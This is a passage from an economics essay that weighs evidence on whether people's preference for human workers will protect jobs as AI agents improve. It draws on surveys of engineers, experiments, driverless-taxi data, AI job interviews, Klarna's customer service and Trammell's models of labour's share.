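Clients of lawyers and consultants look like Becker's customers, whose tastes can persist. Many stay with the same adviser for years and say they trust that person. But the relationship may protect only a small part of the firm's work, as with Imas's doctor, who keeps only the conversation with the patient. Suppose a client pays for 10 hours with a partner she knows and 100 hours of research and drafting by junior lawyers she has never met. If agents take over the juniors' work and she spends some of the savings on doubling her time with the partner, the firm needs 20 hours of human work instead of 110.

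Whose money the client is spending also matters. A person going through a divorce spends her own and may simply want to talk to someone who understands. A company that hires a consultant has competitors, and an executive's preference for a particular adviser adds to its costs. Competition may weaken this preference only slowly, because advice is a small part of most companies' spending. Some of the apparent preference is a wish for someone to blame or sue if the advice is bad, which is a desire for accountability rather than companionship.

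A preference for dealing with people protects software engineers less than it protects lawyers. Most people who use an app never meet anyone who built it, and Borretti argues that they only care whether it works. Any preference that saves engineers' jobs would have to come mostly from colleagues and owners.

### What agents can do in software now

The collaboration argument is about what happens once agents do tasks better than people, and in software they do only some tasks better. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system.

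Two months later OpenAI published a sequel, subtitled "The jagged frontier", which estimated how often agents finish a task without help. In October they completed 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI therefore still has good practical reasons to employ engineers, so its staffing is little evidence of whether it would keep them just because people like working with other people.

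Agents also cost more than the $20,000 in the example if people use them heavily. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Some used as much as $23,000 worth in a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and these researchers were using AI to do more as well as to save labour. Even so, a manager with a team budget can now choose between hiring another person and buying much more computing.

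Writing more code doesn't lead to an equal increase in finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in which AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to the deciding and checking that people still do.

### What engineers do when they can ask a machine

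The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic (2025), which in August 2025 surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and examined records of how they used its coding tool, Claude Code. Staff now went first to Claude with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee sent it 80 to 90 per cent of their questions. Another said they relied on their team 80 per cent less, but that the remaining 20 per cent was crucial and still meant talking to people.

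About half of those interviewed said the way their team collaborated hadn't changed. Others saw less of their colleagues. One was glad not to take up a co-worker's time, but another disliked the standard reply, "have you asked Claude?", because they enjoyed working with people in person. A third found it "sad that I 'need' them less now". A senior engineer missed the questions junior staff used to bring, but acknowledged that Claude answered them more effectively and that the juniors learned faster.

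These remarks are useful because asking a colleague took little effort and no money. People who said they liked working with others still took most of their questions to Claude, which was quicker and always available. They did like their colleagues, but not enough to wait even briefly for an answer to a routine question.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so people with strong views were probably overrepresented. Their answers weren't anonymous, and they were talking to their employer about its own product. The models they used are also more than a year old, and agents have improved a lot since.

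A more recent account suggests that the loss has grown. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for the Claude Code team, told a podcast that her team worked with agents so much that "it could start being a lonely experience" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*). Anthropic responded with hackathons, where staff build things together, and lunches where pairs of engineers show each other how they use Claude. Fung thought both had worked and said she learned something every time she watched a colleague.

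This is one manager's description of one unusual team, but it does show a preference for other people's company strong enough that an employer set aside working hours for it. As in the engineers' example, the cheap remedy was for existing staff to spend more time together. Meta seems to have reacted similarly. Members of its 6,500-person Applied AI team complained of menial tasks and little contact with other employees, and the company's chief technology officer promised bigger budgets for travel and social events. Meta also laid off 8,000 workers this year.

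Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described having the same preference. He told a conference in Sydney in May 2026 that he had briefly let AI write his emails and messages and had found it "surprisingly dehumanising", according to the news agency AAP. *We try to think out loud* (2026), an account by the conference's host, Commonwealth Bank, adds that personal communication takes up a huge amount of his time. He went back to doing it himself, which did not require hiring anyone.

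### What developers and other workers say they want

Surveys of developers are much larger than Anthropic's study, but they mostly ask about usefulness. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked in which situations people would still want to ask another person for help if AI could do most coding tasks. Of the 29,163 who answered, 75 per cent chose "When I don't trust AI's answers". About 62 per cent chose ethical or security concerns, 61 per cent wanting to understand something fully, and 58 per cent learning best practices. Only 4 per cent thought they would no longer need help from people.

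Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents its survey results as evidence of a need for "real human connection". The responses don't support that reading very well. Distrust of AI's answers is an instrumental reason to ask a person, and it disappears if those answers become reliable. The options included no intrinsic reason, such as enjoying the conversation, so developers with that preference could record it only under "Other", which 6 per cent chose. In the same survey, about 17 per cent of people who used agents agreed that these had improved collaboration within their team, far fewer than agreed with any other benefit listed.

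In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48 per cent of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its output, and 7 per cent trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. The company calls this a huge increase in trust since 2025, but the 2025 question was about accuracy and offered different answers, so the results aren't comparable. In 2026, 72 per cent of respondents turned to colleagues for specific answers, more than looked in the code or the documentation. That makes sense if colleagues know things that nobody has written down. On a separate question about where they look for answers, 70 per cent said they ask an AI.

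Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). People who like asking other programmers for help are probably over-represented.

Some surveys of other workers suggest that colleagues are less popular than the collaboration argument assumes. In *If every employee starts managing agents, how does a company change?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz cites a survey that asked employees why they had turned to AI instead of a colleague. The most common reasons were that it was always available (42 per cent), was fast and good (30 per cent) and never ran out of ideas (28 per cent). In a survey described by Fortune (2025), 67 per cent of the heaviest AI users trusted AI more than their co-workers, and 64 per cent said they had a better relationship with AI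 than with their co-workers.

Some 88 per cent of the same heavy users felt burned out, and they were twice as likely as others to consider quitting. Employers have a financial reason to keep teams together if working mainly with AI makes people leave. If replacing one of the four engineers in the earlier example costs $100,000, and working without a fifth colleague raises each engineer's chance of leaving from 10 to 20 per cent a year, the expected extra cost is $40,000 a year. A company would take that seriously, but it would still be cheaper than paying an extra $180,000 for a fifth engineer. It is also unclear whether AI caused the burnout, since people who were already overworked or at odds with their colleagues may have turned to AI more.

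For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) surveyed a broader group of workers, asking 1,500 people in 104 occupations what they would like AI to do in 844 of their own tasks. Workers were positive about handing over 46 per cent of the tasks to an agent, even after being asked to think about losing their jobs and how much they enjoyed the work. In 45 per cent of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the AI. Among the workers who voiced worries about AI, 45 per cent mentioned a lack of trust, 23 per cent losing their jobs and 16 per cent the absence of a human touch.

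The study shows that many people want to stay involved in their own work. It provides much less evidence about whether they want other people involved, because the partnership it examined is with a machine. Its respondents were also workers, not the employers or clients who pay them.

### Experiments with human and AI teammates

Experiments can show whether a human teammate adds anything that an AI doesn't. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants spent a day developing new product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Experts then scored the ideas without knowing who had produced them.

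Pairs without AI produced work 0.24 standard deviations better than individuals without it, enough to move an average entry from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 above the same baseline and pairs with AI scored 0.39, so a second person added almost nothing to average quality once the first had AI. But pairs with AI were more likely to produce ideas in the top tenth, which gives a company that needs a few excellent ideas a practical reason to keep people working in pairs.

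Participants who used AI also reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety and frustration than those who worked alone without it. People working alone with AI felt about as good as people in human pairs. This is some evidence against the collaboration argument, since people who want to work with others should miss having a partner. But the experiment lasted only a day, and a new tool can be exciting for that long. Fung said that her team became lonely only "after a while".

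In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 2,310 people with either another person or an AI agent to create advertisements. People paired with an agent sent fewer social messages and produced more per person. They wrote better text, while human pairs produced better images, and the two kinds of team did about equally well when the researchers ran the advertisements online. The participants were strangers doing a short task, so they had little shared history or common purpose to lose. A proper test of the argument would have to replace some members of an established team with AI agents for months, then ask the remaining members how much pay they would give up to get their colleagues back.

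### Developer jobs so far

Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in June 2026, cite a study by Federal Reserve economists which found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for three years, there would be roughly 9 per cent fewer jobs than without AI. The study didn't count self-employment, so some of the missing engineers may be working for themselves.

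Several companies have mentioned AI when announcing large job cuts, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it was usually the cause. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs after its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic, and Snap cut about 1,000 after an activist investor had demanded savings. Since March 2025, New York State has asked firms that file notice of mass layoffs to say whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only one firm had ticked the box, in a notice covering 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to tick it, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, which such notices don't record.

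They give two explanations for the continued growth. People still have to decide what to build and answer for the result, and cheaper software leads customers to buy much more of it. Neither explanation involves a wish for human company. If employers were hiring to satisfy that wish, they would be paying people for work that agents could do as well and more cheaply, and the employment figures contain no sign of this. The slowdown in hiring is evidence against it, since a team that valued human company would be adding colleagues.

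In software, the preference for colleagues seems so far to have changed how people spend their working hours more than how many people have work. Engineers who miss each other get hackathons and shared lunches, and Altman answers his own messages. The preference might save a job where a person is already nearly as good value as the agents, or where an owner with money to spare wants a partner. These cases could become more common if engineers' pay fell a lot, because colleagues would then have to give up much less to keep them. None of the surveys or experiments measured what people would give up for a human colleague, so the $5,000 in the example is a guess. The true figure would have to be about nine times as large for the fifth engineer to keep her $200,000 salary.

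## The case that buyers want the result, whoever delivers it

The engineers who missed their colleagues are also customers, and Borretti thinks people care much less about human company when they are the ones paying. He says most people see their own work as meaningful and everyone else's as a means to an end. They talk about experience, reputation and trust when selling, but as buyers they want things cheap, fast and convenient, and would rather not deal with anyone if all else is equal. He much prefers Waymo's driverless taxis to Uber because no human is involved, even though he says Waymo is slower and costs more.

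Borretti adds that if everyone on Earth listed the jobs they would like machines to do, the combined list would include every job. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that every job would disappear, because a job is at risk only when enough of its own customers are willing to switch. Suppose a town has ten trades and each resident wants to automate just one, with opinion spread evenly. The combined list would include all ten trades, but nine in ten residents would want to keep people in any given trade.

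### Why a fixed taste for people might not be enough

A footnote to Borretti's essay contains a stronger argument, based on a simple model of how buyers choose. A buyer gives each option a score for every aspect she cares about, such as price, delivery time or trust in the brand. She multiplies each score by a weight that measures how much she cares, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

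value of an option = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + (weight₃ × score₃) + …

Having a person do the work is one of the aspects buyers weigh, and Borretti expects the others to increasingly favor AI. Biology limits how fast a person can work, and Baumol's cost disease makes people more expensive over time. Computers are already fast and cheap, and AI improves far more quickly than people do. The gap between the total scores for AI and for people widens until only a buyer who puts extreme weight on having a human would still choose one.

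A hypothetical customer needs a haircut. Having a human barber is worth 30 points to her, and she loses one point for every dollar she spends and half a point for every minute she waits. She would have to wait ten minutes for the barber. A machine charges $10 and has no wait.

| Situation | Barber's total | Machine's total | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber charges $30 | 30 − 30 − 5 = −5 | −10 | Barber |
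| Barber charges $40 | 30 − 40 − 5 = −15 | −10 | Machine |
| Barber charges $40, and she is richer, so a dollar costs her half a point | 30 − 20 − 5 = 5 | −5 | Barber |
| As above, and the machine's haircut is better by 12 points | 5 | −5 + 12 = 7 | Machine |

She likes barbers equally in all four rows. In the second row she leaves because the barber's price has gone up, as Borretti predicts. The third row shows an effect that his footnote leaves out and Imas relies on. An extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, so the same fondness for barbers is worth more dollars to her.

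Borretti's conclusion also depends on the machine's advantage continuing to grow. As with the piano lessons, only better quality can increase that advantage indefinitely, unless barbers keep getting more expensive. Haircuts can probably get only so good, but medical treatment may be able to improve almost without limit, and a patient who prefers human doctors might have to give up years of life to keep seeing one.

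Susskind similarly thinks people are unlikely to have what economists call lexicographic preferences for human doctors or judges, meaning that no amount of anything else could make up for losing the human. He thinks this unlikely because people would choose the machine if its results were good enough.

Susskind also considers the possibility that the weight on humans drops below zero, so that buyers prefer a machine. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program able to compose like the great composers would have to wander the world and feel joy, loneliness and grief. Susskind instead imagines listeners who value a piece of music because a machine made it. They might think the machine draws on everybody's recorded experience rather than one composer's life. For Borretti, the weight is already negative when he chooses a taxi.

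### People who made games and then bought them

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes close to directly testing the claim that people value their own work differently from other people's. In its experiment, 296 people each designed three computer games and then became customers for games that other participants had made. They began with a plain black-and-white game, similar to Tetris or Pong, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. Another AI designed games without human help, but it had only one attempt at each game and couldn't test the result.

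Each customer stated the most she would pay, up to a dollar, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the basic version. A computer then drew a price at random, and she paid that price only if it was below her limit, so she had no reason to overstate or understate the limit. Customers offered an average of 47 cents for games that AI designed alone and 37 cents for games that people designed.

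The designers valued their own work. About 81 per cent were at least moderately proud of their games, and 72 per cent would pay for a personal link to play or share them. They expected customers to pay 9 cents more for their own games than for the AI's. In a second study, 180 creative professionals, some of whom made games for a living, expected a 17-cent advantage, but they also lost to the AI.

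The researchers told some customers who had designed each game and left others to guess. Pooling all the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when customers didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent gap is well within what chance would produce. Customers who were told could correctly say afterwards who had designed the game in 93 per cent of cases. Customers chose the AI's games for their quality, rating them more fun, more polished and more creative. The researchers found no sign that customers valued knowing a human had made the game, even when the human would receive the money.

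These games make a preference for people rather hard to detect, however. All of them contained AI-written code, and an amateur contributed about 60 words of instructions. The customers were strangers who played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that customers might care more if they got to know the designer, and that the result may not carry over to markets like music and books, where a few stars attract most of the audience.

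### Taxis without drivers

Driverless taxis test Borretti's argument better than an experiment does, because many passengers in several American cities choose every day between a car with a driver and one without. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, analysed nearly 95,000 rides in and around San Francisco between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives the average fares from that analysis.

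| Service | Average fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo (no driver) | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla (car drives, with a human safety monitor) | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

Price and speed don't explain why passengers chose Waymo over Uber, since on average they paid $2.22 more and waited two and a half minutes longer. A passenger who values her time at $20 an hour gave up about $3 to ride without a driver, or about $1 if she would have tipped the Uber driver. Choosing an Uber is much weaker evidence of a preference, because the passenger may like having a driver or may just have wanted to get there sooner for less money.

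Passengers could be paying the extra $3 for several reasons. Some want to be alone, as Borretti does. Others may think the car drives better, and there is some support for this. In an analysis of more than 270 million miles, described by Fortune in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Axios also mentions novelty, which should fade. The premium has shrunk since Obi's first survey in mid-2025, as Waymo cut its prices while Uber and Lyft raised theirs. Obi (2026) now puts it at 12 to 27 per cent. The novelty might be wearing off, or Waymo might just have more cars to fill.

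Alongside its first study, Obi surveyed more than 500 riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. About 70 per cent of those who had used Waymo preferred it, though they were presumably keener on driverless cars to begin with. Among all respondents, 43 per cent would pay more for Waymo but more than half wouldn't, so the absence of a driver seems neither to attract nor to deter most passengers much.

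Some people now also ride with Waymo out of habit. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced an invitation-only membership for its most frequent riders, who pay a monthly fee for priority pick-ups and 10 per cent back on their fares. Such a membership would appeal only to people who already intend to ride often.

Waymo's robotaxi service has spread quickly. By September 2026 it ran in 13 American metropolitan areas (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Fortune put its traffic at more than half a million rides a week in November. That month Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide after several of its cars entered a construction closure in California.

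Human drivers may already be losing work to driverless cars. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other changes in the city could have contributed. Still, passengers could have protected drivers by refusing to ride in driverless cars, and many paid extra to ride in them instead.

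### Job applicants who could choose their interviewer

A job interview looks more personal than a taxi ride, since the applicant has to talk about her own life to someone who will judge her. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 67,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned each one to a human recruiter, an AI that spoke over the phone, or a choice between the two. The AI said at the start that it was an AI. Applicants knew that a human recruiter would later review every interview and decide whom to hire.

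Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI. The figure was 82 per cent among remote applicants and 69 per cent among those who came to a recruitment office, where a human recruiter asked them which they preferred.

The two economists think convenience was a main reason. The AI could interview people whenever they liked, including as soon as they received the invitation, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. Applicants already waiting in the office had less to gain from this, which fits the lower figure there. The procedure may also have helped the AI a little, because when a remote applicant didn't reply in time, the AI called to explain how it worked and ask for a decision.

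Applicants also had tactical reasons for their choice of interviewer. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes later work by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who assume that people choose the interviewer they expect to impress more. Those who chose the AI scored lower on the language and reasoning tests. They may have expected a machine to be easier on them, or felt less embarrassed in front of it. Among applicants who were assigned an interviewer and answered a survey, 6.0 per cent of those interviewed by a person reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.3 per cent of those interviewed by the AI. A wish to avoid people can therefore be as instrumental as a wish to deal with them, since an applicant who picks the AI because she expects fairer treatment has no objection to a fair human recruiter.

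The AI did the job well. It covered more of the topics on the recruiters' list, which gave them more to go on.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These are increases of 12, 18 and 17 per cent. Of the firm's recruiters who answered a survey, 61 per cent had expected AI interviews to be worse than theirs. In the latest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company, which had no role in the analysis.

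About a fifth of applicants who had a choice asked for a human interviewer, and 5 per cent of interviews with the AI ended because the applicant refused to go on talking to it. Applicants also found the AI interviews less natural. But most had come for a job, and those interviewed by the AI were just as likely to recommend the firm to a friend, and about as likely to accept a job offer, as those interviewed by a person.

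The experiment weakens the idea that people will insist on a human whenever a conversation is personal or the stakes are high. It doesn't measure a human premium, because the applicants paid nothing and had no reason to expect a recruiter to do more for them. Recruiters also still made the hiring decisions, and some applicants might have chosen differently if the AI had made those too.

### Klarna and the customer who wants to speak to someone

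People who argue that AI can't replace the human touch often mention Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. The company's workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left and weren't replaced, and he hoped to reduce it to 2,000. In 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Finextra's *Klarna rethinks AI customer service push* took this as an admission that customers often still want to talk to a human.

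Siemiatkowski's promise was narrower. He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person if they wished, PYMNTS reported in *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He was also testing a system in which agents log in from home when they choose, like Uber drivers, and hoped it would replace the few thousand human agents Klarna employed through other companies.

Meanwhile, the AI did more of the work. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* puts its workload at that of 800 full-time employees after people had taken over more of the complicated cases. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski claimed that it was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna had cut costs too hard at first and needed people for problems the AI couldn't handle,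 which is a quality problem that better AI could remove.

In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said that AI would not fully replace human customer service. CX Foundation (2026) reports that he also said nobody at Klarna had lost their job, because the company had cut back on outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled. That may be accurate for Klarna's own staff, but agents at the outsourcing firms may have lost theirs. GPA says the company did lay off staff.

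Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna's longer-term plan is for AI to answer easy questions and for human help to become a "VIP experience", and that the company is recruiting some of its agents from among its customers. Siemiatkowski still expects to reduce both headcount and outsourcing.

"VIP" suggests a luxury, and if customers turn out to want more human help as they get richer, Imas could cite this as support for his view. But customers can want the option of a human without using it often. Suppose 1,000 customers all say they would leave a company that had no human agents, and 30 of them call one in a given month. The company can satisfy all 1,000 on this point by employing enough people for 30 calls. Klarna hasn't published the most useful figures, such as how many customers ask for a person when the AI has already solved the problem.

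### Donations and songs

Persuading people to give to charity seems to depend on personal contact, but AI has done it better than professionals in text chats. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. People chatted by text with either a canvasser or an AI, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about an unrelated subject, those who chatted with a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who chatted with the AI gave 21.3p more.

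The result reflects the quality of the conversations. It doesn't show whether the donors would have preferred a person, because they didn't know whether they were talking to one. The AI gave them concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and they rated it above the canvassers for empathy and for how enjoyable the conversation was. In separate experiments on political opinions, the AI lost its advantage over the best human debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

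The charity is the customer here, and it wants donations. Donors might turn against an AI fundraiser if they knew it was one, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The study gives a charity better reasons for caution. The conversations were between strangers, in writing, with a pound at stake. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. Canvassers who meet people face to face, or who want them to give every month for years, may do better than these did.

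Recorded music seems to support the opposite conclusion. In October 2026 the French streaming service Deezer reported, in "AI music toggle lets users filter content", that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but they account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Even that share may overstate genuine listening, because up to 85 per cent of streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by software that plays songs repeatedly to collect royalties. If 85 per cent were still fraudulent and AI-generated tracks had 2 per cent of streams, genuine plays of them would make up about 0.3 per cent of all streams.

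Some listeners surely want human musicians, and Deezer would hardly have built a switch for filtering out AI music if nobody had wanted one. But the low streaming figures for AI tracks have other explanations. Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so listeners rarely come across them by accident. Most people also listen largely to artists they already know, and a new song by an unknown human gets few streams as well. Many of the AI tracks are probably poor, since anyone can upload hundreds for free, and people who upload them to collect fraudulent royalties don't need them to be good.

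A fair test would compare AI tracks with new songs by unknown human musicians, recommend both equally often, and randomly vary whether listeners see a label. If the label alone drove listeners away, that would be evidence of a human premium. Conlon and Schwardmann did this for games and found no such effect, but they also said that music might be different. A song can matter to a listener because of who wrote it and why, while few people who play a one-minute game think about its designer's life.

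Borretti accepts that art has this human side, but he thinks a listener can ignore it and just enjoy the sound. He asks artists how much of their audience would leave if a machine could produce equally pleasing work instantly at almost no cost. He says nobody can answer yet, because AI isn't good enough.

### Errands and relationships

A common reply to Borretti is that people avoid strangers when they are running errands but seek people out when they want the relationship itself. A passenger wants to reach the airport, an applicant wants the job and a Klarna customer wants her refund. On this view, their choice of machines doesn't show what they would want from a singing teacher, let alone a therapist or a companion.

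The reply fits most of the evidence here, and it also fits Puntoni's tattoo study. Borretti himself allows for it, since he expects a "relational economy" to survive in which having a human face is part of the job. His examples are podcasters and people whose job is to take the blame when something goes wrong. But he doubts that this economy will be large, because he suspects that some podcast listeners would prefer endless AI talk on whatever subject they like.

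One weakness of the reply is that nobody can sort services into errands and relationships in advance. Susskind thinks many doctors and lawyers misjudge which kind of service they provide, and the game designers overestimated how much customers valued their ideas. The same service can also be both, since some customers want to confide in their barber and others just want a haircut.

Familiarity may matter more than the type of service. The games, interviews and fundraising chats all involved strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts might do better against AI, and they point to research showing that text messages between friends can be unusually effective at getting people to vote. If so, a barber with regular clients has some protection that a new barber lacks. Clients who would never leave a barber they have known for ten years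 may still try the machine when that barber retires. The preference would then slow automation for as long as today's relationships last, and employment would shrink mainly because fewer people could get started.

Many of the relationships people care most about are also unpaid. A commuter who likes a silent taxi may be saving her conversation for her husband. If machines run her errands and she spends the extra time with friends, she can prefer people to machines in everything that matters to her without employing anyone. Her preference creates paid work only if she also spends money on something like a singing teacher or dinner at a restaurant with waiters.

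## The case that the preference lasts but labour's share still falls

Even if people keep paying for singing teachers and waiters however good machines become, workers could still end up with a shrinking share of the economy's income. Trammell expects this to happen, although he begins his Forethought essay with the best argument he can find for the opposite.

### A model that favours workers

Standard economic models of automation predict that labour's share falls towards zero once machines can do everything people can. Trammell thinks they get there too quickly, because they leave out goods that need a human by definition. He imagines a person who consumes machine-made goods and human work, and whose satisfaction depends on them like this:

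u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here u is her satisfaction, which economists call utility. K is the amount of machine-made goods she has, and L is the amount of human work, such as concerts. The number e is about 2.718, and e^(−K) falls from 1 towards zero as K grows from zero. Machine-made goods can therefore give her up to 10 points of satisfaction and human work up to 1, so she likes human work only mildly and could do very well without it.

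The price of human work depends on how much satisfaction one more unit would give the consumer, which economists call marginal utility. Here marginal utility is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work, and prices settle in proportion to these two numbers. If a concert ticket and a toaster cost the same but the ticket would add twice as much satisfaction, people would buy tickets instead of toasters until tickets cost twice as much.

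Spending on each kind of good is its price times its quantity, and labour's share is the part that goes to human work. Trammell keeps L fixed, because there are only so many people, and lets K grow. With L at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit of them | Value of one more unit of human work | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
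| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between the first row and the last, machine-made goods become ten times as plentiful, but their price relative to human work falls about 8,000-fold, so people end up spending almost nothing on them. The exact numbers don't matter much, because labour's share rises towards 100 per cent in any version where L stays fixed and machine-made goods can give only a limited amount of satisfaction.

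The formula also makes human work a luxury. Suppose the average person has 5 units of machine-made goods and 1 of human work. Someone with less than 38 per cent of the average budget would then buy no human work, while a very rich person would spend about five-sixths of her money on it. Most standard models can't produce this result, because they assume rich and poor divide their budgets in the same way.

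### Other things stay scarce

Workers win in this model because everything except human work becomes plentiful. Trammell doubts this, first because many other things will stay scarce too. Nobody can make more natural beaches or historical artefacts, and the sky has room for only so many private jets. Minerals are limited, and companies with patents can restrict supply. These things make up a small part of the economy today, but so do human performers. Mining is 1.2 per cent of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 per cent.

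Other goods keep their value because people use them to compete with one another. Two companies in a lawsuit might each hire ten AI lawyers, then a thousand. Neither gains an advantage, but neither can safely cut back. If only the relative amount matters, doubling everybody's legal services halves the value of each unit, so total spending on them stays the same. Trammell thinks the same could happen with weapons, cybersecurity and marketing. Even a small amount of such spending would change the table. If it were a constant 1, in the same units as the prices, labour's share at K = 10 would be 27 per cent instead of 99.

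Imas expects rich people to compete for status by buying human work. Trammell replies that they can also compete by owning things, as they already do with sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies, or by trying to be the richest. Once machines can build machines, people earn no wages from that kind of competition.

It might also come to dominate the economy. Trammell asked Patel to imagine one rich person who eventually has all the machines he wants and another who never does, perhaps because he dreams of exploring the universe. The second saves more, so in the long run he owns most of the wealth, and the economy mainly produces what he wants. Someone who wants to fill space with happy artificial minds for moral reasons would have the same effect.

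### An hour with a person is an hour without the machine

In the first formula, a concert is worth the same to its audience whatever else they could be doing. Trammell thinks this is unrealistic, because enjoying human work takes time. He offers a second formula:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is now the fraction of her time that she spends on human services, from 0 to 1, and N is the quality of what machines provide. She gets 1 point per unit of time spent with people and N(1 − e^(−K)) points per unit of time spent on machine-made experiences. If K is 2 and N is 1, machine-made experiences are worth about 0.86 points, so she spends all her time with people (L = 1). If N rises to 1.2, they are worth about 1.04 points, and she stops seeing people for entertainment (L = 0).

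The price of human services doesn't appear in this formula, so she wouldn't want them even if they were free. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films, even ones he would mildly enjoy, because of the time they take. Passengers who prefer driverless taxis might likewise turn down a free ride with a driver. Trammell extends the argument to other things people have a limited amount of. A meal made by a human cook uses up appetite that a tastier machine-made meal could have satisfied, and a handmade chair takes up room in the house.

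The switch is so abrupt only because the formula values a tenth hour with people as much as the first, which most people probably don't. A woman who prefers machine entertainment on most evenings may still want a human singing lesson on Tuesdays, so better machines would shrink the market for lessons without ending it. The argument is also weaker for services that people need at a particular moment. A patient lying awake in hospital gives up little by talking to a nurse, though a machine that is better company would still compete for that hour.

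### New things to buy

Trammell's third argument, the one he and Imas have debated most, is about invention. If Coca-Cola and 7Up had been the only soft drinks and the supply of 7Up had increased enormously, Coca-Cola would have taken a growing share of spending on soft drinks. The company even had an advantage over workers, since it could limit its own supply to keep the price up. Yet the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales has fallen from more than 50 per cent in 1940 to less than 20 per cent today, because rivals kept inventing other drinks.

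He makes the same point about whole economies by imagining an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who notices that people are getting better at producing horses, cheese and yurts, but that a song takes as long to sing as ever. The economist predicts that people will one day have all the horses they want and spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, spending on singers is still close to zero, because people came to want cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

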